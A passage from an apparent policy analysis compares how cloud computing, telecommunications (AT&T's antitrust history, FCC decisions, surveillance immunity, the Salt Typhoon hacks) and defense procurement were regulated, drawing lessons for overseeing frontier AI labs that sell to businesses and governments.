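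American inquiries have produced less. The Federal Trade Commission asked for evidence on cloud companies' practices in March 2023, and in late 2024 it opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that included its cloud business. Neither step set a rule. A 1962 law does let bank supervisors examine companies that provide services to banks, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia in 2019.

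### How long the first rules took

The delay between the market's growth and its first binding rule depends on which rule we treat as the first. The table lists EU rules because the EU has gone furthest in regulating cloud computing.

| Date | What became binding on cloud companies | Full years since AWS began | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Basic security duties, with checks only after signs of a problem | 12 | Security officials |
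| October 2024 | Stricter security duties, with routine inspections of large providers | 18 | Security officials |
| September 2025 | Easier switching and limits on fees, under the Data Act | 19 | Commission, business users |
| November 2025 | Supervision as critical suppliers to finance | 19 | Financial regulators |
| December 2026 | Gatekeeper status, with duties from June 2027 | 20 | Competitors, competition authorities |

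In 2018 EU legislators asked cloud companies to write their own codes of conduct on switching. The codes had little effect, and in 2022 the Commission proposed binding rules in the Data Act. This resembles the Dutch takeover code that companies ignored, except that EU regulators acted when the voluntary rules failed. The Data Act has already had effects outside the EU, since Microsoft extended its lower multi-cloud fees to the UK in September 2025.

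The cloud escaped regulation for twenty years, about as long as the consumer services did. Amazon opened its marketplace to outside sellers in 2000 and LinkedIn launched in 2003, and they became gatekeeper services under the EU's Digital Markets Act 23 and 20 years later. The cloud was late only in comparison with other services that the same regulator was looking at on the same day. EU legislators wrote the Act mainly in response to consumer platforms, so without public concern about those platforms there might have been no Act to extend to the cloud.

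The EU's security rules fit the argument even less well. In 2018 the EU put cloud services in the same lightly supervised category as online marketplaces and search engines. Under the 2024 rules, authorities can inspect large cloud companies routinely, but they check marketplaces, search engines and social networks only when something suggests a breach. Officials gave the business service stricter oversight than the consumer ones because they considered how much damage a failure would do.

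### Microsoft and the US government

The US government is a good test of whether anyone can enforce rules on a dominant supplier in practice, because it buys a great deal from Microsoft, employs security experts and can investigate its suppliers.

In May 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud email service and read the messages of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations. They used a stolen signing key, a kind of digital master stamp, that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

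The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, through an alert that department staff had written to look for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert worked because the department paid for Microsoft's most expensive license, which included detailed activity logs. Customers on cheaper licenses could have been hacked the same way with no means of noticing. After the incident, Microsoft agreed to give more customers those logs at no extra charge.

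The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the government set up in 2022 to study major incidents, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft needed to overhaul its security culture. It also criticized the company for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the theft uncorrected for months. The board could not fine anyone or compel testimony.

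Microsoft nevertheless responded. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security ahead of other priorities, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to security goals. In June its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before a House committee. The board lasted only until January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. At the time, the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Ending it required no vote in Congress and attracted little notice outside the security world.

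In June 2024 the news organization ProPublica published the account of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer who had spent years urging the company to fix a weakness that Russian hackers later exploited. Harris said that managers resisted partly because admitting the flaw could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a large government cloud contract. Microsoft replied that protecting customers was its highest priority. If Harris is right, the prospect of selling to a demanding government customer gave Microsoft a reason to hide the flaw.

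A second investigation, published in July 2025, revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. Under the arrangement, which had existed for about a decade, American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but many lacked the skills to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said it had told the government how the arrangement worked, but several former officials had never heard of it. Within days of the article, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work and the defense secretary ordered a review.

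A federal program checks whether cloud services are secure enough for agencies to use. In 2026 ProPublica reported that the program's reviewers had complained in late 2024 that Microsoft's documentation was too poor for them to judge the security of one of its government clouds. The program approved the service anyway, in part because agencies were already relying on it.

So official customers did discipline Microsoft, but they rarely used their power as buyers to do it. Microsoft changed its conduct after the State Department's discovery led to a published report, and again after a press investigation embarrassed the Pentagon. The government did not take its business elsewhere after either episode. Its own inspectors could only have refused approval, and that became impractical once agencies depended on the product. This dependence gave a single supplier the structural power described earlier.

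### From cloud computing to AI models

Competitors, business customers and financial supervisors pushed regulators to examine cloud computing, with little help from voters. They complained about fees, licensing, switching and outages, which cost them money. None of them had a similar reason to complain about harm to people outside the industry. An AI lab that overcharges banks or locks them in can therefore expect regulators to step in eventually, even if the public has never heard of it. The same pressure would do little for people whose insurance claims a model wrongly rejects.

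Outages are also easy to notice. Users know at once when an app stops working, and reporters can name the cause within hours. Many failures of AI models are harder to spot, like the stolen key, which went undetected until one customer with unusually good logs went looking. Rules that give customers detailed records at no extra charge may therefore do more for oversight of business AI than rules designed around outages.

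Some of this delay should not recur with AI. Lawmakers had fifteen years or more to get used to the cloud as a dull technical service, whereas officials reacted to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The EU's duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT launched. But ChatGPT, a consumer product, helped make those duties a political priority, so the EU's speed is partly evidence that regulators act faster on consumer products than on business services.

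Customers can also leave an AI lab more easily than a cloud company, as Spellbook's shift toward OpenAI suggests, but this could change as labs sell agents that store a company's files, permissions and working habits. A regulator who wants to be able to suspend a model has reason to keep switching easy. The British and European cases suggest acting early, because they began after customers were already locked in.

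Regulating cloud companies is becoming a way to regulate the labs. In July 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, but less than a year later the Commission called AI decisive. Duties on cloud companies could therefore affect the terms on which a bank buys Claude or GPT. Selling more to banks could also bring a lab under direct supervision, if financial regulators came to consider it as critical as AWS. The lab would then face inspections and demands for documents that chatbot use, however widespread, could not trigger under the same law. But the supervisors' job is to keep banks running, so they would have much more reason to ask what happens if the model goes offline than whether it can help someone write a computer virus.

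## Telecommunications: a public network with business and defense customers

Phone companies sell to nearly every household, to businesses and to the armed forces, often over the same wires. Regulators, courts and Congress have dealt with separate disputes over each kind of customer while the companies stayed much the same, so their history can help show how much the type of customer matters within one industry. The history of cloud companies can't, because they never had a mass public as customers.

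### AT&T and the Pentagon

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system. It owned the long-distance network, most of the local telephone companies, and a manufacturer, Western Electric, that supplied them with equipment. In January 1949 the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the manufacturer into three companies.

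By the early 1950s AT&T was also an important military supplier. According to the website History of Computer Communications, it built missiles, managed Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, and would soon win a major contract for SAGE, an air-defense computer system. AT&T used this position to defend itself against the suit. Judge Harold Greene described how in his 1982 opinion in a later case, *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, drawing on a congressional investigation.

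In February 1952 the president of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help suspend the case until the Korean War ended. The attorney general refused. AT&T tried again when President Eisenhower took office. In June 1953 the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, told AT&T's general counsel that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case", according to the counsel's memorandum. Soon afterwards the new defense secretary, Charles Wilson, sent Brownell a letter that AT&T had written, warning that the loss of Western Electric would damage critical defense projects.

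The settlement of January 1956 let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license its patents and stay out of every business except regulated communications. Western Electric could make equipment only for the government and for AT&T's own group of companies, the Bell System. A federal judge approved these terms after a brief hearing.

The Pentagon's support was only one reason for this result. Eisenhower's antitrust chief had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to quickly resolve as many as he could. The settlement also hurt AT&T more over time, because it kept the company out of the computer business for 26 years. Still, AT&T kept its manufacturer, which it had asked the Defense Department to protect.

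In 1958 a House subcommittee revealed Brownell's private advice to AT&T, and the affair became one of the few major scandals of the Eisenhower administration, as Shanahan (1974) recalled in the New York Times report *Company Replies*. The hearings damaged the reputation of the Justice Department's antitrust division, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Some of the division's staff resented the settlement for years and wanted another chance to win in court.

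The Justice Department sued to break up AT&T in November 1974. Shanahan reported that the new suit accused the company of shutting out competitors mainly from services for businesses, such as private lines between a firm's offices. Much of the pressure came from MCI, a rival that wanted to sell long-distance service, and little came from households. Colonel George Bolling, an army communications officer, wrote in *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (1983) that there had been no public outcry about the cost of telephone service.

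Households might have defended AT&T. On the day of the suit, its chairman, John deButts, warned that a breakup would make telephone service worse and much more expensive. This was a serious argument because long-distance revenue helped pay for local service. Bolling cites a congressional lawyer who put the subsidy at $5 to $7 a month per subscriber. So AT&T had fairly content customers as well as a military that depended on it.

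In February 1981, a month after President Reagan took office, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department not to accept any breakup of AT&T that would disrupt the network the military used to control its strategic weapons. In April his deputy, Frank Carlucci, asked the department to drop its suit altogether. The attorney general and the deputy attorney general had both stepped aside from the case because of past ties to AT&T, so the decision fell to William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division. Baxter told reporters he intended "to litigate it to the eyeballs."

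The Defense Department then sent Baxter a study that predicted a "lethal long-term effect" on network planning if the Bell System broke up. AT&T offered the study to the court as evidence, and Greene held a hearing on its origins. In his memorandum of August 1981, also titled *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, Greene found that AT&T's staff had supplied almost all of the study's technical content, though they had not drafted it. Nobody at the Defense Communications Agency, which produced the study, seemed to have the skills to check that content. AT&T was also the only private company the agency invited to comment on the draft.

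Greene admitted the study as evidence, because the department had held the same opinion since at least 1956, but he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent one. He also found that the agency's lawyers had engaged in "direct cooperation with a defendant" in the government's own lawsuit.

On 8 January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies, which held more than three-quarters of its assets. The agreement let it keep Western Electric and Bell Laboratories and freed it from the restrictions of the 1956 settlement. AT&T and the Justice Department argued that they were merely modifying that settlement, so the law requiring public review of antitrust settlements did not apply. Judge Greene called this reasoning "disingenuous", invited comments and received more than 600. He then insisted on changes, one of which let the local companies keep the profitable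 Yellow Pages directories to help hold down household bills. The court entered the final decree, the *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), on 24 August, and the breakup took effect on 1 January 1984.

The Pentagon objected and won a clause requiring the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. AT&T also had to give those companies priority technical support until September 1987. Bolling noted that the clause did not specify the contact point's staff, funding or authority. Greene agreed that these concerns were legitimate and promised to review them.

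The military depended on AT&T at least as much in 1981 as in 1953, so dependence alone can't explain why its support protected the company the first time but not the second. In the 1950s the attorney general wanted to end the case, and Wilson's letter gave him a respectable reason that nobody outside the government could examine. In 1981 Baxter, the official in charge, wanted to win, and a judge could ask in open court who had supplied the Pentagon's facts. AT&T also feared that Congress might impose worse terms than Baxter's.

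AT&T's success in 1956 later counted against it. When Greene reserved the power to enforce the breakup himself, he cited the company's cooperation with the two departments since the 1950s as a reason not to leave enforcement to the Justice Department.

### Business lines and home broadband

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates interstate communications in the United States. In 2017, under the same chairman, it ruled on both a service for businesses and a service for households, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

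The business service is a dedicated line with guaranteed speed and reliability. A bank might use one to connect a branch to its data center, and a mobile phone company might use one to connect its towers. Regulators long called this "special access" and now call it business data services. The lines brought in almost $45 billion in 2013, according to the FCC's *Business Data Services in an Internet Protocol Environment* (2017). Few households have ever bought one, but they pay for the lines indirectly through the prices of other things, as they do for cloud services.

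The FCC capped what established local telephone companies could charge for these lines. In 1999 it began to lift the caps in places where competitors had installed equipment in enough of the telephone company's buildings, which it took as a sign that customers had a choice. But a competitor's equipment in a downtown exchange did not necessarily help a customer in the suburbs, and in August 2012 the commission suspended the policy because it was "not working as predicted."

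In December 2012, the commission then ordered companies to supply better data, and the last group had until February 2015 to comply. In May 2016, 17 years into the dispute, the commission, under a Democratic majority, declared some contract terms used by the four largest telephone companies unlawful and proposed a new system of regulation.

In April 2017, under a Republican majority, the commission instead ended most of the price controls. The only Democrat, Mignon Clyburn, dissented strongly in a party-line vote, according to Kelley Drye's *Business Data Services Order*. Controls remained only for older, slower lines running to a customer's premises, and only in counties that failed a test of competition, as the law firm Wiley explained in *The FCC Adopts New Framework For Business Data Services Regulation* (2017).

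The commission had a serious case. Competitors of the established telephone companies earned $23 billion of the $45 billion in 2013, and cable companies' sales of business lines were growing by about 20% a year. The commission argued that even one competitor with a network within half a mile would hold prices down, because a customer could ask that company for a bid. But a national total is weak evidence about the choices a customer has in a particular building. The commission acknowledged high barriers to entry, and it lacked the data for the standard test of a market's boundaries, which is whether a sole supplier could profitably impose a small, lasting price increase.

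Hardly anyone outside the industry noticed the decision. TeleGeography, a telecommunications research company, described it a year later and added, "If this is the first you're hearing about it, you're not alone." The companies that challenged it in court, Sprint and Windstream (2017), were carriers that bought lines from larger rivals. In 2018 an appeals court upheld most of the order but threw out the part on lines within the network, because the commission had not given proper notice of it. The commission adopted that part again in 2019.

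Net neutrality, the household issue, drew far more comments. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and apps, or charging more for faster delivery. When the commission proposed repealing them in 2017, it received a record of more than 22 million comments, but nearly 18 million were fake, according to an investigation by the New York attorney general (Arbel, 2021).

The fake comments came from both sides. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million, and a 19-year-old college student who favored keeping the rules apparently produced another 7.7 million, Government Technology reported. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, and three marketing firms that had supplied comments for the campaign agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV.

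About four million comments remain after the fakes are removed, still a very large number for a technical proceeding. The commission repealed the rules anyway in December 2017, again on a party-line vote. The fakes made the genuine comments easier to dismiss, because officials who disliked them could question whether they came from the public.

| Date | Business lines | Net neutrality |
|---|---|---|
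| 1999 | FCC begins to lift price caps | No rules |
| 2010 | No change | First binding rules |
| 2012 | FCC stops lifting caps and orders a data collection | No change |
| 2014 | No change | Court strikes down most of the rules |
| 2015 | Last companies' data due | FCC adopts stricter rules |
| 2016 | FCC rejects some contract terms and proposes a new system | Court upholds the stricter rules |
| 2017 | FCC ends most price controls (April) | FCC repeals the rules (December) |
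| 2018–2019 | Court upholds most of the order and FCC restores the rest | California passes its own rules |
| 2024 | No change | FCC restores the federal rules |
| 2025 | No change | Court strikes them down (January) |

Public attention did not save net neutrality in 2017. Republican commissioners disliked both sets of rules, and within a year of gaining a majority they had removed the net neutrality rules and cut back most of the other set. Looking only at 2017, one would conclude that attention made no difference.

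When Democrats regained a majority on the FCC in 2023, they restored net neutrality within about seven months but did not bring back price controls on business lines. California also passed a net neutrality law that survived a court challenge, but states couldn't offer business customers similar protection because they can't set the price of interstate lines. Public attention kept net neutrality alive as an issue after a defeat, while business lines moved toward deregulation, except from 2012 to 2016, and stayed deregulated.

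Technology may explain part of this. Business customers were moving from the older lines to faster ones, where competition was stronger, so the case for bringing back price controls was weaker by 2023. The federal outcome also ended up the same, because the 2024 net neutrality rules never took effect.

The record on business lines resembles quiet politics, except that both sides had powerful companies. Sprint could afford economists and lawyers, as Microsoft's competitors could in the cloud disputes. The buyers produced years of detailed evidence and won a partial victory in court, but they still lost overall. They complained only about price, not harm to outsiders.

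### Immunity for helping the government

In the surveillance dispute the victims were consumers and the public was paying attention, but Congress protected the companies anyway.

In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the government had been monitoring the international calls and emails of people in the United States without warrants. President Bush confirmed that he had authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to do this after the September 2001 attacks. Telephone companies had helped, and their customers sued, including residential telephone and internet users. The courts combined 33 lawsuits against companies such as AT&T, Verizon, Sprint Nextel and BellSouth, according to The Washington Times (2011).

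The government had protected AT&T in a similar dispute in 1976, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed the company for documents that President Ford considered too sensitive to disclose. Ford instructed AT&T to refuse "as an agent of the United States", according to a letter in the Ford Library. The executive branch then went to court to stop the company from handing the documents over. A company that works for an intelligence agency may therefore be unable to answer to legislators even when it is willing.

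After 2005 the government again asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that they would expose state secrets. In 2006 a judge refused to dismiss the main case against AT&T, because the government and the company had already said enough to make the program's existence public. The companies faced years of litigation, demands for documents and possibly large damages, so they and the administration turned to Congress.

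*Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Liu, 2008), a report for Congress, traces the act's passage. The House passed a surveillance bill in November 2007. The Senate added immunity for the companies in February 2008, and the House removed it in March. Both chambers accepted a compromise that summer, and Bush signed it on 10 July.

The law required judges to dismiss a lawsuit if the attorney general certified either that the company had helped after receiving written assurances that the president had authorized the program and that it was lawful, or that the company had not helped at all. A judge could reject the certification only if "substantial evidence" did not support it, a fairly easy standard for the government to meet. Nobody had to decide whether the surveillance, or the companies' part in it, had been legal.

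Supporters argued that intelligence agencies depend on voluntary cooperation, and that companies would stop cooperating if their help exposed them to lawsuits. Opponents replied that Congress had created penalties for illegal wiretapping to make companies refuse unlawful requests. Both arguments have some merit. A company that receives a secret request from the president, with a written assurance that it is legal, can't easily investigate whether that is true. But if such an assurance always protects the company, it has little reason to ask questions.

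The immunity was a prominent issue in the Democratic presidential campaign, and thousands of Barack Obama's supporters used his campaign website to urge him to oppose it. He had promised to do so, but he voted for the final bill after the Senate voted 66 to 32 against removing the immunity.

The appeals court upheld the law in December 2011 and, on the same day, revived two lawsuits against the NSA itself (JURIST's *US appeals court upholds telecom company immunity law*, 2011). Judge Margaret McKeown reasoned that the plaintiffs could still go to court because the law gave immunity only to the companies (Claims Journal's *U.S. Court Upholds Telecom Immunity for Surveillance*, 2011). But the main surviving case ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance was legal.

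Money is unlikely to explain the protection. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA planned to pay telecommunications companies $278 million that year for access to their networks. Even if AT&T and Verizon had received all of it, it would have been about 0.1% of their combined revenue. The companies mattered to the government because the calls ran through their equipment. A trial would have examined the government's conduct along with theirs, so officials who defended the companies were also defending themselves.

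Public attention had some effect, mostly on the government. In January 2007 the administration put the program under the supervision of the special court that handles foreign intelligence warrants. The companies paid no damages, and the 2008 law that protected them also gave that court a continuing role.

### Salt Typhoon and the security ruling

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government. In autumn 2024 American officials confirmed that the group had broken into several telephone companies, and by the end of the year the White House had counted nine. The hackers collected records of who had called whom, especially around Washington, and obtained the calls or texts of a much smaller number of people in politics and government. Their targets included the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates for president and vice president. They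 also copied some information about court-ordered surveillance requests.

On 16 January 2025, four days before the change of administration, the FCC announced a legal ruling in response. A 1994 law requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. The commission ruled that the same law requires them to secure those networks against unlawful access. It also proposed requiring companies to certify every year that they have a plan for managing security risks.

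The industry's trade associations asked the commission to withdraw the ruling. On 20 November 2025, the commission, which had a Republican majority, voted two to one to withdraw it and drop the proposal. The majority argued that the commission had misread the law and that the companies had already agreed to improve their security. Anna Gomez, the dissenting Democrat, objected that voluntary promises would not stop hackers working for a government.

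The legal objection was reasonable. The 1994 law requires a company to ensure that any interception on its premises has proper authorization, and Congress may not have meant this as a general duty to keep hackers out. The commission could have answered the objection with a narrower rule. Instead it relied on cooperation, only a year after one of the most serious known intrusions into American communications.

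The intrusion suggests that a large consumer base does not reliably produce scrutiny. These companies have hundreds of millions of customers, and the victims included the next president. But customers' phones kept working, their bills did not change, and the companies reportedly notified few of the people whose records the hackers had taken, so ordinary subscribers had nothing to complain about, as they would have in an outage.

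Subscribers also never received an official account of what went wrong, because the Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members before it could report on Salt Typhoon. The telephone companies therefore avoided the kind of detailed public report that Microsoft had faced. The change of administration explains this better than any difference between the companies' customers.

### What this means for the four premises

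The best support for the premise that firms with fewer consumers draw less attention comes from two FCC decisions made in the same year. The decision on home broadband drew millions of genuine comments, while the one on business lines went almost unnoticed. The premise has limits, as the Salt Typhoon hacks show, because consumers pay attention to what they can see. A lab with a popular chatbot would not necessarily attract more scrutiny for a stolen model or a security failure than a lab without one.

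The history gives less support to the premise that less public attention means weaker rules. Net neutrality had the public's attention but has no federal rules, and the phone companies received immunity during a presidential campaign. AT&T lost most of its assets in a case that concerned business services and that households had not asked for. Attention seems to have mattered most to whether an issue returned after a defeat. Party control of the commission explains more about the decisions themselves, but four American episodes can't cleanly separate its influence from that of attention.

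AT&T's breakup is also evidence against the premise that nothing can replace public pressure. A competitor, an antitrust official and a judge brought it about, though consumers had not demanded it. But the business-line dispute shows that competitors can lose, and that they mostly pursue their own complaints.

The same premise holds up well for government buyers, however. The Defense Department twice tried to protect AT&T from the Justice Department, and the administration that had used the phone companies for surveillance asked Congress to protect them from their customers' lawsuits. Neither buyer used its position to make the companies answer to anyone else. A frontier lab whose models the military relies on could ask for a letter like Wilson's. The letter's success may depend on whether the official who receives it is free to refuse and whether anyone can find out who wrote it.

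## Defense contracting: what a government buyer checks

The Pentagon defended AT&T, but it also inspects its suppliers more closely than most private customers do. Auditors review defense companies' costs, testers try out their weapons, and a losing bidder can delay a contract for months. If frontier labs faced all of these checks when selling to governments, the premise that nothing replaces public pressure would be wrong, at least for government buyers.

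But most of these checks protect taxpayers and soldiers, and a model can pass them and still harm third parties. Suppose a lab sells the Pentagon a model that picks out military vehicles in drone footage. The lab charges an honest price and delivers on time, and the model meets its specification but occasionally mistakes a family's car for an army truck.

### Checks on price

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 made open competition the normal way for federal agencies to buy. A company that loses can file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. A prompt protest usually stops work on the contract until GAO rules. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, companies filed 1,688 protests, according to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025). GAO ruled on the merits of 380 and upheld 53, or 14%.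 Agencies often correct a mistake before GAO rules, and counting those cases, 52% of protesters got some relief.

Only a company that could have won the contract may protest the award, so the family in the car cannot. The company also has to show that the agency broke the rules of the competition. A rival lab's protest might reveal that the vehicle model did badly in trials, but only if the agency had ignored its own criteria for accuracy.

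When an agency buys without competition, it has no rival bids to compare the price with, so a 1962 law still known as the Truth in Negotiations Act requires the supplier to hand over its cost data and certify that they are accurate. The government can recover any overcharge that results from false figures. The Defense Contract Audit Agency examines the costs that companies bill, and Cost Accounting Standards prevent a company from moving expenses between commercial and government work to suit itself. These checks all concern price, so an auditor who found that a lab had overstated its engineers' hours would have no reason to examine how its model behaved.

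These checks have gaps even on price. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general sampled 47 spare parts from TransDigm, which makes aircraft components, and judged the profit excessive on 46 of them. Most of the orders were too small to require certified cost data. The inspector general could only recommend that the Pentagon ask for a refund, and TransDigm agreed to repay $16.1 million after a House committee publicly questioned its executives.

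### Checks on performance and conduct

Testing a weapon before it reaches the troops is the check most likely to catch the faulty vehicle model. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that operational tests show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications. The military services run the tests. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees them for the largest programs and any others it chooses, and reports to Congress.

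The office judges whether a weapon is effective, suitable, survivable and lethal. Harm to civilians is not a separate criterion, but effectiveness partly covers it, since a missile fired at a family car is wasted. Testers would report how often the model was right, but a commander might accept an error rate that people living under the drones would not.

Inspectors general investigate fraud, waste and misconduct from inside each department, and can look into harm to outsiders. The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. He examined how the people who ordered the strike had reached their decision, a separate question from whether a supplier had sold them faulty equipment. GAO can study almost anything Congress asks about, including civilian harm, but agencies may ignore its recommendations. By August 2026 the Pentagon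 had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations on weapons testing that GAO had made in December 2025, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the proceeds. The law can apply to faulty software. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle a whistleblower's claim that it had knowingly sold public agencies video surveillance software that hackers could break into. A lab could therefore be in serious trouble for hiding its model's tendency to misread cars, but it would not have made a false claim if it disclosed the error rate and sold the model anyway.

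Suspension and debarment are the harshest sanctions. Suspension excludes a company from new federal contracts during an investigation or court case, and debarment excludes it for a fixed period, usually up to three years. Both are meant to protect the government from irresponsible suppliers rather than to punish them, so a company can often avoid a ban by showing that it has reformed. Officials mostly use these powers against fraud and bribery, but the rules are broad enough to cover harm to outsiders. In November 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP, a major fuel supplier to the military, after the company agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill. The suspension lasted about 16 months.

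So a determined official could use several of these powers on behalf of the family in the car, but none of them requires officials to look for that kind of harm.

### How scandals built the system

Defense companies sell almost nothing to consumers, but the public ridiculed their prices in the 1980s. Between 1983 and 1985, Americans learned that the Navy had paid $435 for a hammer and $640 for a toilet seat. Anyone who had bought a hammer could see that $435 was absurd, although the price was partly an accounting quirk. The contractor had divided its engineering costs equally among the parts on a long list, so the hammer carried the same $420 share as complicated electronics, and the Navy may not have overpaid for the list as a whole.

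Congress was already worried about weapons that did not work. It created the testing office in 1983 after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The Senate voted for the office by 91 to 5, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. In 1985 the defense secretary canceled the Sergeant York, on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. Congress passed the 1984 competition law and, in 1986, a much stronger False Claims Act while the spare-parts stories were still recent.

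In 1985 President Reagan asked a commission under David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, to review how the Pentagon managed its money. The commission's polling found that the average American thought almost half of the defense budget was lost to waste and fraud. The commission itself blamed rigid procedures more than dishonesty. It recommended that the Pentagon buy more commercial products and that companies adopt their own codes of ethics. Dozens of defense companies adopted such codes.

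The case for trusting defense contractors looked weaker after June 1988, when the FBI revealed Operation Ill Wind, a secret investigation that had begun in 1986 with a tip about a consultant selling inside information on Navy contracts. Prosecutors eventually charged more than 60 people and companies, and a former assistant secretary of the Navy went to prison for taking bribes. By November Congress had passed a procurement integrity law, which restricted what officials could reveal about bids and when they could discuss jobs with bidders.

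These events support the premise that public attention strengthens rules, but count against the premise that companies escape attention if they don't sell to consumers. Americans reacted to the hammer as taxpayers. They could be just as angry if the Pentagon overpaid a frontier lab, provided the story was as easy to understand. API bills are much harder to joke about because they depend on how much text a model reads and writes.

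The subject of a scandal also seems to determine what the new rules protect. Overpriced parts led to more competition and stronger fraud law, bribes led to rules against bribery, and weapons that failed soldiers led to a testing office. Harm to foreign civilians led to almost no change in procurement law, but it has occasionally changed Pentagon policy. In 2022, after newspapers exposed errors in the Kabul strike and others, the department set up a program to reduce civilian harm. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) linked to its earlier report that the department had since cut its civilian protection staff and brought in AI assessments.

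### When the Pentagon needs the supplier

A ban is a credible threat only if the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. In 1992 it suspended General Electric's jet-engine business over a fraud involving engines for the Israeli air force. It lifted the suspension after five days, although the company pleaded guilty that summer and paid $69 million. When the Project On Government Oversight reviewed the 43 largest federal contractors in 2002, it found that 16 had criminal convictions and that GE was the only one the government had suspended or debarred.

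GE may have convinced officials in five days that it had dismissed the right people and improved its controls. The law allows a decision on those grounds, and outsiders can't tell whether this one was well founded or just convenient. But a small supplier that the Pentagon could easily replace would have had more trouble getting a hearing so quickly.

The Pentagon then made itself more dependent. In 1993 its leaders told defense executives that their companies should merge because shrinking budgets could not support them all. According to a 2022 Pentagon report on competition, the number of large aerospace and defense prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the department, had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five: Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman.

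A government can suspend a supplier more easily when it has another one to buy from. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units because the company had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents during a competition for launch contracts. It also moved about $1 billion of launches from Boeing to Lockheed, and kept the suspension in place for 20 months. It could do this because Lockheed had its own rocket. In 2006 the two companies combined their launch businesses, with the Pentagon's support. From then until it certified SpaceX in 2015, the Air Force would have had almost no way to launch its largest satellites if it had suspended the combined company.

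The Pentagon does not yet depend on a single frontier lab. It signed up four of them in 2025, and in May 2026 eight companies agreed to put AI on its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). Some of the eight supply chips or cloud computing rather than models, so fewer than eight are interchangeable labs. Still, the Pentagon can drop one of these labs more easily than it could drop the only company able to launch its satellites. That gives it leverage, at least until units come to depend on one lab's model.

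### Exemptions for commercial technology

The checks were designed for companies that sell mainly to the military. A software company that sells the same product to thousands of businesses would have to build a separate accounting system to comply with all of them, and many such companies refuse. Laws passed in 1994 and 1996 took up the Packard Commission's advice by requiring agencies to prefer commercial products that meet their needs and generally exempting suppliers of those products from certified cost data requirements and the Cost Accounting Standards. The reasoning is that if private customers freely pay a price, the market has already tested it.

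This makes sense for laptops but works less well for a new model with few buyers. It also doesn't show whether a product harms people who will never pay for it, because a private buyer has no more reason than the Pentagon to test for that.

Other transaction agreements go further. These US government contracts are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, so officials and suppliers negotiate the terms from scratch. Congress first allowed them for defense research in 1989 and later extended them to prototypes and production. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), Pentagon commitments through them rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. The 2024 figure was about 2% of the defense budget. Nearly all the growth came before 2022, and GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026) describes spending as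 steady since then.

Officials told GAO that other transaction agreements were quicker to award and attracted companies that would not otherwise work with the military. Under a standard contract, the government can end the deal on its own but the supplier generally can't, while some other transaction agreements let the supplier leave without the government's consent. Officials also said they get less information about costs under these agreements, and need experienced staff to write in protections that a standard contract includes automatically. Ten of 18 weapons projects GAO studied had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for production, partly for those protections.

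The agreements are meant for "nontraditional" contractors, which are companies of any size that have not recently held a contract with full cost accounting duties. Microsoft counted as nontraditional while receiving $1.7 billion through these agreements between 2021 and 2024. One agreement, for augmented-reality headsets, was potentially worth $21.9 billion before the Army scaled it back. The headsets had hardware and software problems, and the Army decided to hold a new competition after committing about $1.4 billion.

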